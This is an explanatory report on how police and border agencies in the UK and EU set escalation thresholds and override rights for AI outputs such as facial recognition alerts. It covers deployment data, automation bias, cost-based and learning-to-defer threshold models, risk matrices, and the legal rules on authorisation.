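# Override rights and senior review of AI-assisted decisions in law enforcement: how escalation thresholds are set and whether they change outcomes

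## How an AI output becomes a police decision, and who can overrule it

Police forces, border agencies and immigration services use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out people for attention. Software matches a face in the street to a photograph, ranks the pictures in a custody database or scores the chance that someone will offend. An officer then decides what to do about the result. The rules for these tools usually require a human to make that decision, and many also require some decisions to be escalated to a senior officer, a judge or a panel of legal and ethics advisers.

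An override is a person's decision to disregard, change or reverse an AI system's recommendation or flag. Escalation means passing a decision to a more senior, more expert or more independent reviewer before it takes effect. The escalation threshold is the numerical or verbal condition that makes this compulsory. Overrides and escalation both rely on a person noticing the software's errors and having the authority, time and inclination to act on them.

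### From camera to arrest

Live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of people the police are looking for, goes through the whole sequence in minutes. On 18 March 2026, the Metropolitan Police set up cameras on the High Road in Wood Green, north London. The force's public register of such operations, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists five and a quarter hours of filming that day, about 31,360 faces, a watchlist of 17,338 images, 22 alerts and ten arrests.

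Before any of this, an authorising officer of a stated minimum rank has to approve the deployment and can refuse. Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), which governs a pilot on part of the railway network, that officer should refuse if less intrusive methods would achieve the same aim.

The software turns each sufficiently clear face on camera into a set of numbers, compares it with the numbers for the watchlist images and produces similarity scores. The match threshold is the score above which the system reports a possible match. In Wood Green it was 0.64. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong alerts but more missed suspects, according to the UK government's public guide, *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025). Below the threshold, the system deletes the passer-by's biometric data and no officer sees the comparison. The threshold therefore also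 limits human review, since officers can reject an alert but nobody can overrule the system when it doesn't issue one.

A facial recognition alert shows the face from the street beside the face from the watchlist, and this is the first point at which a person can override the system. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the national guidance for forces in England and Wales, calls this check "adjudication". An equipment operator and an engagement officer, who may approach the person, consider whether something about the subject (a head covering, a downward glance), the system or the surroundings (glare, rain) has affected the result. British Transport Police give the engagement officer the final say, and an alert should not automatically lead to an approach.

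The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2025) set out a similar split for immigration officers at ports, but with an additional check. A police officer checked the alert, then an immigration officer checked it again. If both saw a match, a colleague approached the passenger. The Home Office issued a second version of the procedures in February 2026.

The officer can also override an alert after meeting the person it flagged. British Transport Police do not accept an alert alone as grounds for arrest, search or detention, so the officer should ask questions and run more checks. If the person refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes that action cannot wait, the officer may use those powers first and check afterwards. Refusing to give a name is not in itself a crime. A commander can suspend or end the whole deployment at any point.

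Even when the match is right, the officer may decide against an arrest. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes officers in Victoria, central London, approaching a man after an alert, questioning him briefly and letting him go. Police later explained that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. At Wood Green, 11 of the 22 alerts ended in no action, yet the register classes only two as false. The system had therefore identified most of the 11 correctly, and officers were not correcting an error when they let those people go.

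The register lists both false alerts at Wood Green as confirmed. Under the College of Policing's definitions, a false alert is "confirmed" only after an officer has engaged with the person. If the Metropolitan Police use the term the same way, both alerts passed the on-screen check and were corrected only after officers had engaged with the people on the street.

Officers' attempts to correct a false match on the street can go badly. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the facial recognition system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to an image of his brother. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest, according to the press summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). A family resemblance that misleads an algorithm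 may well also mislead a person comparing the same images.

Other tools follow the same pattern. In a photo database search, an investigator submits a still from a CCTV camera or phone, the software returns the most similar custody photographs, and a trained operator and then an investigating officer check for a match. Police run over 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, as the Home Office reported in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). Risk-scoring tools use details such as age and past offences to estimate the chance that a person will reoffend or come to harm, and staff consider the score when deciding on release or supervision. Passenger-record systems compare airline booking details with watchlists and preset patterns, and an analyst typically reviews a hit before border officers act.

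A face match is already right or wrong when it is made, but a risk score is a forecast, so an officer who overrides one may wait months or years to learn whether the override was sound. The decision itself may also change what the person does later.

### One case or the whole system

The overrides at Wood Green belong to case-level review, which covers one decision about one person or one operation. System-level review covers whether and how police may use a tool at all: which algorithm, which match threshold, what kinds of watchlist. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, someone halts, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, developers or managers study results over a longer period and then recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system.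 Monthly totals can show a manager that false alerts fall more heavily on one group, which an officer cannot see from a single alert, but they cannot show whether a particular alert has identified the right person.

In the Thompson litigation, the claimants challenged a Metropolitan Police policy of September 2024, which the force adopted after officers stopped Thompson. They argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the cameras. The High Court disagreed and dismissed the claim in April 2026. The ruling does not settle whether the officers who stopped Thompson compared the pictures carefully.

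Reviewers also differ in whether the police can overrule them. A review board is a standing panel, usually with legal, ethics and technical members, that advises on or approves police use of AI. The police chief can overrule a board with advisory powers, but a board with binding powers can stop a project. The same distinction applies to individual decisions. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document* directs the approving officer to consult the force's lawyers, data protection staff and facial recognition team before London officers search a temporary collection of images for one investigation. The approving officer still makes the decision. Under the first immigration procedure, by contrast, a director who was not the authorising official could veto deployments.

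A body can have binding power over police decisions without being independent of the police. British Transport Police require their Facial Recognition Tactical Board to approve all decisions, documents and changes concerning live facial recognition, but the force's head of intelligence chairs the board. Independent authorisation means approval by a judge or a body outside the police. Ministers announced an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), but it may oversee the technology without approving each use in advance.

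### Why some cases go upward

The reasons for sending a case to a higher reviewer reduce to four grounds: ambiguity, severity, sensitivity and novelty.

A case is ambiguous when the evidence is uncertain or reviewers disagree about it. For example, the still may be blurred, the score may be only just over the match threshold, or the operator may see a match when the officer does not. Ambiguous cases do not have to be escalated. In the Home Office's first immigration procedure, approaching someone required both reviewers to see a match, so, as worded, a disagreement ended the matter without senior review. This is quicker than escalation and less intrusive for the passer-by, but it allows one over-cautious reviewer to let a wanted person go.

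Severity means that the consequence is grave, such as arrest, detention or the use of force. The case for a senior decision is stronger when the intrusion is graver, but waiting for one is harder to justify when the threat is also grave. British Transport Police let a more junior officer authorise a deployment when there is an imminent threat to life, and a senior officer then decides whether it may continue. The cameras may already be running by then, so the senior officer's decision is a review after the event rather than escalation in the sense used here.

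Sensitivity concerns the people and activities that a tool affects, including children, protests, journalists and health. British Transport Police treat hospitals, places of worship, legal advice centres, polling stations and schools as inherently sensitive, because a person's presence there may reveal something private. For database searches, the Metropolitan Police recognise a heightened expectation of privacy in images of children, images from medical settings and pictures of someone before a gender transition. When British Transport Police officers assess whether the policing gain justifies the intrusion, a sensitive location makes the intrusion harder to justify, but it does not by itself move the decision from the authorising officer to someone else.

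A use is novel if the tool is new or if an existing tool is used for a new purpose. British Transport Police left missing people off their watchlists when the pilot began in February 2026, pending further assessment of the effects on data protection and equality. The Metropolitan Police require fresh approval when officers want to search a temporary image collection for something beyond its approved purpose. They have also limited a new tool for checking the identity of someone an officer has met to a small number of trained users for six months. Novelty is mostly a matter for system-level review, because the doubt is about the tool rather than the person on camera.

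The drafter of an escalation rule can specify in advance what counts as severe, sensitive or novel. For example, a supervisor can see from the paperwork that someone wants to put a camera outside a school. But a rule for escalating ambiguous cases depends on someone having doubts, so it doesn't apply if the first reviewer accepts an alert without hesitation.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person may act on a wrong prompt, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Relying on a good tool is not in itself bias. At Wood Green, a reviewer who accepted every alert would have been right 20 times out of 22, by the register's own classification. That is a good reason to trust the alerts, but it also means that officers see false ones too rarely to stay watchful for them.

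Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a reviewer gathers cues until they justify stepping in. A cue may be missing from the screen, or the reviewer may overlook or misread it. People are poor at watching passively for long periods, explanations of an AI output do not guarantee that they understand it, and productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. A reviewer who notices a problem also needs permission to intervene, the skill and willingness to do it, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

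Escalating a facial recognition match to a senior officer does not guarantee that an error will be caught. A senior officer who receives the match along with a junior colleague's agreement has two reasons to accept it, and may know less than the colleague about the conditions in which the camera captured the face.

### Reversals, errors and harm

"Changing outcomes" can mean three things. The first is reversing AI outputs, which is by far the easiest to count. The reversal rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes. The second is reducing errors, so that decisions are right more often after review than they would have been without it. The third is reducing later harm, such as wrongful stops and arrests, crimes that police could have prevented, and people being deterred from joining lawful protests. Gaube and colleagues use this third standard, judging oversight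 by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

A reversal rate proves little on its own. Suppose a system issues 100 alerts, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects ten. If she rejects the ten wrong ones, no errors remain. If she rejects ten at random, she will on average discard nine right alerts and let nine wrong ones through, for a total of 18 errors, compared with ten without review. Her reversal rate is 10% in both cases. A rate near zero is just as hard to interpret, since it may reflect accurate software, inattentive reviewers, or officers who held back weak requests because they expected a refusal.

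When an operator rejects an alert at the screen, nobody speaks to the person in the street, and under the College of Policing's definitions the alert counts as false because the operator judged it so. The operator's judgement is then the only evidence that the alert was wrong.

Fewer errors do not necessarily mean less harm, because much depends on when someone catches the error. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports the Metropolitan Police's account that it made 962 arrests following live deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, none of them after a false alert. The system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them black. Officers caught all ten errors before making an arrest, but only four before making a stop. Errors also differ in severity, yet in a tally of mistakes a missed rape suspect counts the same as a commuter whom officers delay for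 a few minutes. Even when a match is correct, a camera outside a clinic can do harm if it keeps patients away.

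## How a threshold can be calculated

One way to set an escalation threshold is to compare the expected penalty for each option. In papers of 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a character-recognition machine should decline to classify something instead of guessing. Most later research traces back to those papers, according to Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*. In the simplest version, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a smaller penalty, c. The machine should decline whenever its best guess has less than a 1 − c chance of being right. If c is 0.2, it answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. The decision depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, as *Classification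 with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

Police decisions need a slightly more complex calculation, because stopping the wrong person and missing a suspect are not equally bad, and because the reviewer also makes mistakes. Hu showed in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) that Chow's rule can handle both complications.

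### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that a match is right, W the cost of acting on a wrong match, M the cost of missing a right one and R the cost of a review. The reviewer gets a share e of cases wrong, whichever way the truth lies. The three options then have these expected costs:

- Acting: (1 − p) × W
- Dropping the match: p × M
- Escalating: R + e × [(1 − p) × W + p × M]

The rule is to escalate when the third cost is the smallest. Setting it equal to the cost of dropping gives the lowest p worth escalating, and setting it equal to the cost of acting gives the highest:

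- Lower limit: (R + eW) / [(1 − e)M + eW]
- Upper limit: [(1 − e)W − R] / [(1 − e)W + eM]

Suppose a wrong stop counts as a loss of 20, a miss as a loss of 10 and a review as a loss of 2. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. The table also shows what happens if the wrong action is an arrest, with a loss of 100.

| Cost of a wrong action | Reviewer | Escalate when p is between |
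|---|---|---|
| 20 (stop) | Never wrong | 0.20 and 0.90 |
| 20 (stop) | Wrong in 10% of cases | 0.36 and 0.84 |
| 100 (arrest) | Never wrong | 0.20 and 0.98 |
| 100 (arrest) | Wrong in 10% of cases | 0.63 and 0.97 |

If the reviewer is always right, review has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that the match is correct, is between 0.2 and 0.9. Review has a fixed loss of 2. Dropping the match has an expected loss of 10p, which exceeds 2 once p passes 0.2. Acting on it has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − p), which falls below 2 once p passes 0.9.

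If the reviewer can make mistakes, fewer cases should be escalated at both ends of the probability range. Oversight can introduce its own errors, as Gaube and colleagues warn, and it does the most harm where the right decision was already fairly clear. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 3 if the officer drops the match and 3.7 if the officer escalates it, because the reviewer will sometimes approve a false match that the officer would have dropped.

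If the reviewer is perfect, changing the stop to an arrest moves only the upper limit. The lower limit depends on the choice between reviewing a match and dropping it, and neither can lead to a wrongful arrest. The upper limit rises because acting on a 95% match now costs 5 on average, well above the cost of a review. So high stakes can justify escalation even when there is little doubt. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a hierarchy of medical AI agents. When agents asked for human review despite confidence above 0.90, it was mostly because they had rated the risk as high or critical.

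In the last row, where the reviewer is fallible, the lower limit rises from 0.36 for stops to 0.63 for arrests, so the reviewer should see a narrower range of cases for arrests. This is because the reviewer approves one false match in ten, and each of those costs 100 when it leads to an arrest. At p = 0.5, dropping the match costs 5 and escalating it costs 7.5. On these figures, sending every possible arrest to a senior officer, however weak the match, does more harm than dropping the weak matches.

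That result assumes the reviewer is as likely to approve a false match as to reject a correct one. A stricter reviewer, who approves only 1% of false matches but rejects 19% of correct ones, should review arrest cases where the probability that the match is correct is between about 0.33 and 0.96. The thresholds therefore depend on whether senior officers are told to approve unless something looks wrong, or to refuse unless the match is convincing.

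Sometimes no case is worth escalating. In the stop example, Hu's formulas imply that even a perfect review is not worthwhile if its cost exceeds about 6.7. If the cost remains 2, no case should be escalated to a reviewer who is wrong more than 35% of the time.

At Wood Green, 20 of the 22 alerts were correct, which gives an average p of 0.91. With these invented values, that is slightly too high to justify a review before a stop but well within the range that justifies one before an arrest. Twenty-two alerts are too few to estimate p reliably, and the average doesn't show which matches were weak.

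### Where the costs come from

There is no standard figure for the harm of a wrongful arrest. Doctors have struggled with the same problem for decades. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed thresholds for when a doctor should treat, test or do neither. Their formulas have the same structure as the cost rule, with an imperfect test in place of an imperfect reviewer.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to find the probability of tuberculosis at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Twenty-eight health professionals in Rwanda put it at 52.5%, but a calculation from published figures gave 2.7%. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the equivalent figures were 25% and 5.9%. Clinicians may set higher thresholds because they give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating.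 Including cost and regret in the Rwandan calculation raised one version of the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

Police forces could ask officers how bad they consider a wrongful arrest compared with a missed suspect, or infer this from the officers' past decisions, but the two methods might give very different answers. It isn't obvious which error officers would consider worse. Officers cause the harm of a wrongful arrest themselves, but a missed suspect may go on to hurt someone.

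Another approach doesn't use error costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes limits on the share of cases that the system passes to staff for review. This is easier to administer, since a manager knows how many cases the staff can review. But the limits still affect how many wrong stops and missed suspects the police accept.

### Scores that are not probabilities

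The cost rule requires the probability p, but a face-matching system produces a similarity score, and a score of 0.64 does not mean the match has a 64% chance of being right. Scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that about 80% of cases scored 0.8 turn out to be right.

Even good calibration can fail when police use the software in a new place. Suppose the Wood Green cameras had filmed a similar crowd with a tenth as many wanted people. With the same software and match threshold, the system would have produced about two correct alerts instead of 20, and still about two false ones, so p would have been about 0.5 instead of 0.91.

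Miscalibration can lead to the wrong choice between acting and escalating. If a system reports 0.95 when the true chance is 0.8, the rule allows a stop without review. The stop then has an expected loss of 4, compared with 3.2 for escalating to the reviewer who errs in 10% of cases. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors, and that they proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case.

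Scores often need only to rank cases correctly, not to be exact, according to a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. A force could then check past cases to find the score at which matches become reliable enough, and set the threshold there.

The survey also distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. A novel case here is a single image unlike anything in the training data, rather than a new tool or purpose. Many common models can signal ambiguity but not novelty, so they may give a high confidence score to an image from a damaged camera. A threshold on the score alone would miss that image, so the system would also need a check for unfamiliar images.

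Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues identify both ambiguous and novel cases with a method called conformal prediction. The system compares a new case with past cases with known answers, and keeps each answer that would not make the new case look too unusual. If "match" and "no match" both remain, the case is ambiguous. If neither remains, it is novel. The system accepts a result only when exactly one answer remains.

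The user chooses the error rate in advance, but this rate applies to all cases, and the rate among those the system decides alone can be higher. Suppose the user chooses 5%, half of the results contain both answers, and none is empty. A result that contains both answers cannot be wrong, so all the errors fall in the other half, and the system is wrong in 10% of the cases it decides alone. Earlier papers used incorrect or only approximate formulas for the error rate among these cases. The guarantee also assumes that new cases are similar enough to the old ones that their order does not matter. This assumption may fail when police move a camera from a bright station to a dark street.

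### Learning to defer

The calculation so far assumes a single error rate for the reviewer, but a real reviewer may be excellent with clear custody photographs and poor with blurred night-time stills. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which the software learns from past decisions which cases a particular reviewer handles well. In their example, a model struggles with an unusual, unpigmented form of skin cancer. Chow's approach would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting that cancer, the model should decide. Madras and colleagues proved that Chow's approach is a special case of learning to defer, where the reviewer performs equally well on every case.

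*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that when all errors are equally serious, the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case. A model with a 70% chance of being right should defer to a reviewer with an 80% chance but not to one with a 60% chance. The comparison can also include the burden of consulting the reviewer.

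They also showed why it can be a mistake to train the model first and compare its confidence with the expert's later. In their illustration, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups. A simple model trained on both groups fits neither. If the model is trained alongside the expert, it can be fitted mainly to the smaller group, because the expert can handle the larger one.

Madras and colleagues tested their method on predicting reoffending, using the COMPAS dataset of US criminal defendants. In one test, they made a simulated decision-maker unreliable for younger defendants by reversing its predictions about them 30% of the time. The software learned to refer fewer younger defendants and more older ones to the decision-maker, and the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone.

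This is weak evidence about real courts or police stations, because the simulated decision-maker knew whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which no judge could know at the time. The result also raises a fairness problem. Younger defendants had less access to the simulated human review because the reviewer was bad at judging them. An organisation could train the reviewer instead of limiting these defendants' access to review.

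Standard training methods need every expert's opinion on every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) presents a newer method that needs only some experts' opinions on each one. The analysis in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) does not cover missing data, experts whose behaviour changes or limits on their availability. A police force would face all three problems, and would also need to know whether the matches it had dropped were correct.

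### Queues and tired reviewers

If a team can review only 20 cases a shift, it should take the ones where a review prevents the most expected harm. A review is most valuable where acting and dropping the case have equal expected harm, which is at p = 0.67 in the stop example and p = 0.91 for an arrest, so the best cases to review are not necessarily those with p closest to 0.5. After the most valuable cases, each extra referral brings a smaller gain. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes this pattern in Chow's 1970 results as diminishing returns.

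A referral can also delay other reviews. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, added this congestion to learning to defer, using the example of social media posts awaiting human moderators. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculated the best policy for a system that either accepts an AI answer or sends it to an expert. They counted the extra waiting a referral causes against it, so the threshold changes with the backlog.

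In the stop example, suppose a backlog adds 3 to the cost of each review. The range for a perfect reviewer shrinks from 0.2–0.9 to 0.5–0.75. For the reviewer who errs in 10% of cases, it almost disappears, leaving only 0.64–0.68. This may be efficient, but two people with identical matches could be treated differently because one walked past when the queue was longer. When the queue is full, the model of Saketos and colleagues accepts the AI's answer, but a police force could choose to drop the match instead.

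Saketos and colleagues' system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. After a few lucky answers, it may overestimate the AI's accuracy on a type of case, stop referring those cases, and never get the reviews that would correct the estimate. To guard against this, the researchers use a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions, and assumed that the experts were always right. In street policing, feedback is missing for different cases, because officers often learn whether a match was right when they stop someone, but seldom when they drop the match.

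Reviewers also get tired, and Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, criticise systems that keep the same threshold throughout a session. Their software tracks how many cases the person has handled and keeps the workload between a lower and an upper limit. It was more accurate than earlier methods on image-classification tasks, but the people were simulated. In one simulated pattern, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as they warm up and then falls towards 70%.

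Under the cost rule, if the reviewer's error rate rises from 10% to 30%, the range worth escalating in the stop example narrows from 0.36–0.84 to 0.62–0.71. A tired reviewer should therefore see very few cases, but a backlog tends to give them many.

### A second reviewer who makes the same mistakes

A second reviewer prevents fewer wrongful approvals if both reviewers tend to make the same errors. If each wrongly approves 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will approve 1% of false matches. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both will approve 5.5%. Their errors may be correlated because a family resemblance, like the one in Shaun Thompson's case, could fool both reviewers, or because the second may know what the first decided.

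Consider a possible arrest with p = 0.7, and suppose that a second reviewer sees only the matches that the first approves. Both must agree before an arrest. The expected costs, including 2 for each review, are:

- One reviewer: 5.7
- Two reviewers with independent errors: about 5.0
- Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.5: about 6.0

The second review is worthwhile only if the correlation between the two reviews' errors is below about 0.36, partly because a second veto also loses more genuine suspects. For a stop costing 20, however, the second review isn't worthwhile even if the errors are independent.

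A force could reduce the correlation by hiding the first decision from the second reviewer or by giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as another photograph or proof of where the suspect was. Choosing a second reviewer of higher rank does neither. The first reviewer's assumed 10% error rate may also be wrong for these cases, because false matches from face-matching software tend to be lookalikes. A force should measure reviewers' errors on lookalikes, not on an ordinary face-recognition test.

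### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating probabilities. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high, that determines who must approve the decision. Some policies use similar tiers to refer whole systems, rather than individual decisions, to a board.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a variant for AI. Their grid compares how strongly the system influences the decision with the consequence of a mistake, which combines its severity, its probability and the chance of detecting it in time. They rate automated loan approval as high risk, so a person must keep control of the decision. Appointment scheduling is low to medium risk, so the system can run under supervision.

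A matrix is quick to use and does not require reliable probabilities, but its boundaries can be vague. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend human approval for "medium to medium-high" risk and only supervision for "low- to medium-risk" uses, so a medium-risk system fits both categories. They would also require human confirmation or control for collision avoidance in autonomous vehicles, where a person may have no time to respond. Their matrix does not account for the delay that a review causes or the reviewer's error rate.

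The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described more basic defects in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Very different risks can share a cell, and a smaller risk can receive a higher rating than a larger one. Suppose a matrix divides likelihood and severity into equal thirds, with severity running from 0 to 100. A 35% chance of a harm of severity 35 rates as medium on both scales, and its expected harm is about 12. A 30% chance of a harm of severity 65 rates as low on likelihood and medium on severity, so it gets a lower overall rating, although its expected harm is about 20.

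Cox showed that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more serious harms tend to be rarer. Police errors may well follow that pattern, with many brief mistaken stops and few wrongful imprisonments. He also argued that an organisation cannot decide where to spend its money from ratings alone, because they do not measure how much a precaution would reduce each risk. To decide which cases to escalate, an agency would also need to know whether the reviewer would make a better decision.

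### Rights and trade-offs

A more fundamental objection is that the police are not entitled to weigh a person's rights against costs at all. Suppose that missing a suspected attacker is assigned a cost of 1,000 and a wrongful arrest a cost of 100. If no reviewer is available, the cost rule recommends an arrest whenever p exceeds 0.09, although about ten in eleven people arrested at that threshold would be the wrong person. Someone who believes in a right not to be arrested without good grounds will see this as a defect in the rule. Adding up costs also ignores who bears them. Most of the people whom the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black.

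The usual reply is that any fixed threshold already implies how much worse a wrong stop is than a miss. If officers act only on matches with at least a 0.9 probability of being correct, they accept one wrong stop for every nine right ones at the boundary, which treats a wrong stop as nine times as bad as a miss. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 0.91. A threshold implies a ratio even if nobody states it, and leaving it unstated makes it harder for anyone outside the police to challenge.

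The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that every trade-off is acceptable. A legislature can forbid some actions, or require a minimum level of evidence however harmful a miss might be. The cost rule would then determine which of the remaining cases need a reviewer. In the example of the suspected attacker, a minimum p of 0.5 would rule out the arrests at 0.09.

British Transport Police has a limit of this kind. It does not treat an alert alone as grounds for arrest, except in urgent cases.

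## Legal rules on overriding and authorising individual uses

Under UK and EU rules on police use of face matching, whether a decision must go to someone more senior or independent usually depends on the type of tool, the offence, the source of the images and the time available. None of the main rules depends on the similarity score, so a match at 0.65 needs the same approval as a match at 0.95.

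### Rank and discretion in England and Wales

Parliament has not passed an Act specifically about police facial recognition. Forces in England and Wales use it under their general common law powers, subject to data protection, human rights and equality law. Under College of Policing guidance, which the Home Office summarised in its December 2025 consultation, an officer of at least superintendent rank should authorise each deployment of live facial recognition in writing. If there is an imminent threat to life, or of serious harm to people or property, a force's policy may let an inspector, two ranks lower, authorise it. The inspector must inform a superintendent as soon as practicable, and the superintendent decides whether the deployment continues.

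A rule about the authorising officer's rank is easy to follow, but it gives the superintendent no criteria for refusing a use. The Court of Appeal addressed that problem in 2020 in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition twice in Cardiff, in a shopping street and at a protest outside an arms fair. The judges found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go, so the interference with Bridges's privacy had no adequate legal basis. They also found that the force had assessed the data protection risks inadequately and had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But they did not find that scanning Bridges's face on those two occasions was disproportionate.

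The lower court had treated the officer who checks each match as a safeguard against a biased algorithm. The Court of Appeal did not accept that this check satisfied the force's equality duty, because people also make mistakes, especially when identifying others.

*Bridges* requires written limits on officers' discretion, but it does not require a more senior or independent decision-maker. A force can comply by publishing clearer criteria and leaving the decision with the same superintendent. In April 2026, the High Court upheld a Metropolitan Police policy of this kind in Shaun Thompson's case.

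Written criteria do not guarantee that officers tailor a watchlist to the operation. Liberty, the civil liberties organisation that acted as Bridges's solicitors, reports in its consultation response *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that every Metropolitan Police deployment in 2025 used a watchlist of between 14,919 and 16,883 people. The size barely changed from one area of London to another. Lists of similar size can contain different names, but their sizes would probably vary more if authorising officers fitted each list to its location. Liberty wants bespoke lists of people the police have reason to expect in the area.

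The College's guidance tells forces to take particular care that the case for putting a child on a watchlist is fully made out, but it doesn't require a different person to assess that case. In December 2025, the journalism unit Liberty Investigates reported that forces had put hundreds of children on watchlists, some as young as 12. The police could not say exactly how many children were included or why. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that the number of inclusions might indicate insufficient care.

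### How serious the offence must be

In its consultation, the Home Office proposed that some uses should need no extra authorisation, while others should need approval from a senior officer or an independent body. The level would depend on the seriousness of the harm and the interference with people's rights. Relevant factors included the location, the origin of the data, the number of faces searched and the urgency. The Home Office did not say how to weigh these factors, so it is unclear whether a serious, intrusive and urgent use, such as searching a crowded station for a kidnapper, would call for a more senior decision or a quicker one.

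The consultation suggested that less serious harm might require a higher level of justification and authorisation, while an imminent threat to life might almost always justify using the technology. Police would then escalate the minor cases. This makes sense if the reviewer decides whether the intrusion is worthwhile, since few people doubt that finding a murderer justifies some intrusion. It makes less sense if the reviewer is there to catch false matches, because a wrongful arrest for murder is likely to do more harm than one for shoplifting, and under the cost rule greater harm is a reason to review even strong matches.

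The Home Office also surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. It asked for which offences police use of facial recognition would be acceptable. For live use, the figures included:

| Offence | Share finding live use acceptable |
|---|---|
| Murder | 89% |
| Terrorist activity | 88% |
| Stalking, harassment | 78% |
| Burglary, theft, robbery | 76% |
| Arson or criminal damage | 75% |
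| Drug offences | 67% |
| Fraud | 57% |
| Antisocial behaviour | 56% |

Support for retrospective searches was two to seven percentage points higher for every offence in the survey. There is no obvious place in these figures to put a threshold, since the largest drop between neighbouring offences in the full list is only eight points, between criminal damage and drugs, and even antisocial behaviour has majority support. Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, is more inclined to see a limit. Gikay's *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) takes the 56% figure as a sign that the public might not consider live use proportionate for low-level crime.

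Asked about live use against crime in general, 24% of people surveyed found it always acceptable, 35% usually, 29% sometimes and 8% never. People were warier of the phone app that lets an officer check someone's identity on the street, which 17% found always acceptable and 11% never acceptable. Support for a technology therefore often depends on the circumstances, but these questions don't show whom people would trust to judge those circumstances.

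Existing thresholds often use the maximum sentence as a measure of seriousness. The Metropolitan Police define serious crime as any recordable offence for which an adult could receive a year or more in prison. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) considers this definition too broad to be of any use as a safeguard. The EU's AI Act allows police to use live facial recognition to find a suspect only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years and appears on a list that includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping and drug trafficking.

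The EU's list of offences limits use more than the four-year minimum does. In England and Wales the maximum sentence is seven years for theft and ten for fraud, so both would meet the minimum, but neither is on the list. Big Brother Watch wants UK legislation to name the offences too, because a government could otherwise expand the use of facial recognition just by increasing sentences. A list can still differ from public opinion. Stalking is not on the EU's list, although 78% of the people in the Home Office survey accepted the use of live facial recognition against it.

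Liberty and Big Brother Watch both favour using "qualifying offences" as the threshold for retrospective searches. These include sexual, violent, terrorism and burglary offences, and UK law already uses the category to set how long police may keep DNA and fingerprints. Police therefore know the category, although Parliament designed it for keeping samples rather than searching faces.

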